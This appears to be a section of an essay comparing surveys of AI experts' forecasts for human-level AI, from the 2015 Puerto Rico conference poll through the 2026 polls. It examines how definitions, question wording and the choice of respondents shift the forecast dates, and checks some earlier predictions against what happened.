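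The first group of effects was probably stronger, but nobody can estimate by how much without the individual answers. AI Impacts points out that the people closest to the problem are likely to be both the most biased and the best informed, so it would be wrong to discount the guests as enthusiasts.

### What Tegmark used the result for

Tegmark uses the poll to argue against two opposite claims, that superhuman AI this century is certain and that it is impossible, rather than to predict a date. He counters the first by citing the founders of the field, who proposed in 1955 that ten people could make a significant advance on language, abstraction and self-improving machines in one summer. He counters the second by citing other technologies that were wrongly dismissed, and by arguing that a brain is an arrangement of particles and no known physical law forbids a more intelligent arrangement.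 He then cites surveys such as the one in Puerto Rico as evidence that the leading experts disagree, "so we simply don't know".

From there he argues for starting safety research early, since it may take decades. He writes that it makes sense to begin now as long as nobody can be 100% sure that superhuman AI won't arrive this century. That bar is too low, because it would justify preparing for almost anything. A better condition is the one in the home-insurance comparison, that the risk is more than negligible.

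The argument depends on the spread of the answers, not the median, so it is equally strong whether the median was 2045 or 2055. The disagreement shows that experts had not settled the question, but not that every date was equally likely. People still had to decide how much to spend on safety research and how soon.

The most useful figure for that decision would be the chance of an early arrival, but nobody has published it from the poll. If the research took 30 years and began in 2015, it would finish in 2045, which is just in time for a median of 2045 and ten years early for a median of 2055. On Sutton's numbers, human-level AI would more likely than not already exist by then.

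## How the poll compares with later forecasts

Other researchers polled AI experts on the same subject before and after the Puerto Rico conference, and most of them published their questions and methods. The natural baseline is a survey that the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2016 as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They contacted 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a new term for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing was 2040.

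In 2016 AI Impacts and its partners, with some funding from FLI, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers to the same question from 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019 that used a slightly easier definition.

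Two polls date from 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. In February, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures working on existential risk, polled the people who were coming.

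The last column of the table is the number of years from each survey to its 50% year.

| Date | Survey | Who answered | What the machines must do | 50% year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 people from four expert groups | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27–28 |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico poll | AI researchers at the conference, number unpublished | Unpublished | 2045 or 2055 | 30 or 40 |
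| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 machine-learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | about 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 289 machine-learning researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 738 machine-learning researchers | Same as 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
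| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| February 2026 | Summit on Existential Security | 59 of the people attending | Over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 | 7 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional and at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | 24 |

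Whichever figure is right, the Puerto Rico poll falls in the middle. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. Machine-learning researchers surveyed from 2016 to 2022 expected it to take much longer. The estimate fell back to 24 years in the 2023 survey, and the 2026 expert panel gave the same figure.

The surveys in the table differ in their definitions, their wording and the people who answered, and each of these can move the forecast date by a decade or more. The changes in dates across the table may therefore not reflect changes in expert opinion.

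### What the machines have to do

The forecast moved from 2040 in the first survey to 2061 in the 2016 survey, even though AI was advancing quickly in those years. Much of this change may come from the later survey's stricter definition rather than from growing pessimism. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, wrote that her team changed the definition partly because they feared people had taken the earlier one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

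The 2019 survey included a more direct test of whether opinions had changed. Zhang and colleagues went back to the 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers, using the original definition. The group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant with so few people, but there was no sign that researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner between the two surveys.

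The dates from the two 2026 polls differ by 17 years, and the polls' definitions explain only part of the gap. The summit's definition includes physical work and the expert panel's does not, which by itself should make the summit's date later. Some summit respondents said that robots were the main obstacle, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways. The AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and more than half of the panel has to agree that this has happened, so the panel's date includes the time it takes to convince a majority.

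The panel's 2050 is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100, and the institute then asked for the date assuming that it did. Someone with exactly these views thinks there is only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The median expert put the conditional 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, and the midpoint suggests about 2057 for 62.5%. That year is a better figure to compare with the 50% year in an unconditional forecast.

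### How the wording changes the date

The 2023 survey contains the clearest example of a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. They asked another 774 the same question about every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. But as a group, respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

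Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupation group had first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps it is easier to believe that machines will do "every task" than that they will do some particular difficult job. Grace and colleagues also told only the task group to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

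Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that 2047, the survey's date for the question about tasks, had been reported far more widely than its later date. He combined the answers to the two questions, made some smaller changes to the method, and got a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Whether the two questions should count equally is debatable, but quoting only 2047 as the view of AI researchers leaves out a much later answer from the same survey.

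A smaller change in wording also affects the answers. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, and the other half gave the chance that it would exist by a given year. Both questions should measure the same belief, but in 2023 the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. In 2016, people who named a year gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%.

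If Tegmark described it correctly, the Puerto Rico question asked for a year, the wording that produces earlier dates. The AI Impacts figures in the table combine answers to both wordings. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%, so the figures are not simple medians.

A fairer comparison for the poll is the median answer from people who had to name a year. That was 2057 in the 2016 survey, according to Grace, and 20 years away, or 2043, in the 2023 survey, according to Adamczewski's figures. So the averaging did not cause the 14-year drop between the two surveys.

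The conflict between 2045 and 2055 matters more when the poll is compared with the 2057 figure. If the median was 2055, the Puerto Rico guests expected human-level AI at nearly the same time as ordinary machine-learning researchers did a year and a half later. If it was 2045, the guests were 12 years more optimistic, as one might expect of people who had accepted an invitation to discuss the future of AI. Both comparisons assume that the guests had an equally demanding idea of human-level AI. If theirs was looser, they may have been less optimistic than either figure suggests.

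### Who answered

People from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence had a large effect on the result of Müller and Bostrom's survey. They made up 72 of the respondents, and most participants at those conferences were committed to building such a system. The Oxford group's median was 2040, the same as the overall median. The median was 2048 for people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for both members of the Greek AI association and the field's most-cited authors. But 65% of the Oxford group replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek researchers.

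Müller and Bostrom also describe two earlier conference polls that were about the size of FLI's. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, 21 people gave 2040 for a machine that could pass the Turing test by conversing like a human, and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. At a 2011 conference, 35 people gave 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. Both of FLI's figures are broadly in line with these.

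Forecasts varied widely with where researchers had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. This 44-year gap is larger than the difference between any two rows of the table. Citation counts and years in the field did not predict researchers' answers. Grace adds that more than half of the respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date, so most of them did not know how divided their field was.

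The summit poll most resembles the Puerto Rico poll in kind, since both groups were small and had come to a meeting about the future of AI. Half of the summit's answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest was 2045, the same year that FLI's website reports as the median answer in 2015.

The difference of 12 or 22 years doesn't show how far a comparable group's forecast moved, because the two polls covered different kinds of people. FLI polled AI researchers and had tried to attract mainstream ones to its conference, while the 2026 summit was for people who already led work on existential risk. The selection effect was probably stronger in 2026, because people who expect AGI in the 2070s are less likely to choose that career, and the published results cover only those who agreed to share their answers. The 14-year fall among AI researchers between 2016 and 2023 is better evidence of a real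 change, because the organisers invited people based on their publications and asked the same question each time.

For the same reason, the 2016 survey is better evidence of how ordinary researchers felt about AI safety than the open letter is. Its invitation did not mention the subject, and the answers were confidential. Grace and colleagues found that 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. They also quoted Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives, and two thirds of respondents called the problem at least moderately important. No matching survey exists from before the conference, so nobody can tell how much of this support was new.

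### What two of the organisers expect now

Hassabis and Legg, who helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, now expect AGI very soon. *'It's Soon'* (*The Free Press Journal*, 2026) reported in October that Hassabis expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

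In November Legg provisionally estimated a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is a lower standard, roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can.

Legg has hardly changed his mind. In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, he gave 2028 as the year by which he thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. If he took part in the Puerto Rico poll and gave the same year, his answer was 17 or 27 years earlier than the median. His forecast looks much less extreme now than it did then.

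People who run AI companies have an interest in saying that AGI is close, but they also see unreleased systems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If the same factor of one to three applied to Hassabis's forecast, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. The rule is based on short forecasts and may not hold for longer ones, but the range includes the summit's 2033 and ends well before the expert panel's 2050.

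Recent headlines can make expert opinion sound more settled than this. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. "As soon as" gives the early end of a range, which is not comparable to a median. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could hold that view whether they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 or by 2050.

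### How the 2015 forecasts have fared

It is too early to judge a median forecast of 2045 or 2055, but another forecast from the conference can already be checked. Sutton showed a chart of the best Go programs, which had improved steadily since about 2005, when programmers began using random sampling to search through possible moves. From that trend, he projected that a computer would be world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017, about eight years earlier than Sutton had projected.

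The projection failed because it extended a trend from older programs, while AlphaGo combined search with deep learning. Sutton's own talk had described how deep learning was taking over speech and object recognition. Go is only one game, with fixed rules and a clear winner, so it would be wrong to shorten every 2015 forecast by the same proportion. But the error shows that a steady trend can mislead when a new method arrives.

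The 2016 survey has a more mixed record. Its respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots could do that within about a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They also gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2025. That did not happen, but this is only weak evidence against their forecast, since they thought it unlikely. For 15 of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers predicted later dates in the surveys of 2022 and 2023.

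Even in 2023, after ChatGPT, the dates for narrow tasks came forward by an average of only one year, while the date for HLMI came forward by 13 years. General excitement seems to affect forecasts about distant and vaguely imagined machines much more than forecasts about specific tasks such as folding laundry. The excitement may have been justified, but such a large change in the HLMI date is a reason not to put much weight on any one year's figure.

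More recently, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a benchmark run by the testing organisation METR. The benchmark measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success, based on the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

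Good short-term forecasts do not settle whether the earliest dates for human-level AI are right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at a 2025 forecasting survey whose participants had a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. As a group, they were about right on benchmark scores. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared participants who expected such AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups did about equally well.

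Forecasters could agree on AI's test scores next year and still disagree about how much the scores mean. Someone may expect AI to do well on every test but think the tests leave out most of what makes a person useful at work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that it is hard to tell how well calibrated the experts are because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself.

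The Remote Labor Index, a test that is closer to ordinary work, gives AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

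How close this is to human-level AI depends on which definition in the table one uses. Müller and Bostrom's requires AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human. An AI that matches professionals on two fifths of remote projects does not yet meet that definition, and the index leaves out physical jobs, but a few more years of progress could plausibly be enough for the remote ones. The AI Impacts definition covers every task, so even a score of 90% would not meet it. Sutton's definition might not be met at any score, because it requires people to understand the principles of intelligence, which freelance projects do not test.
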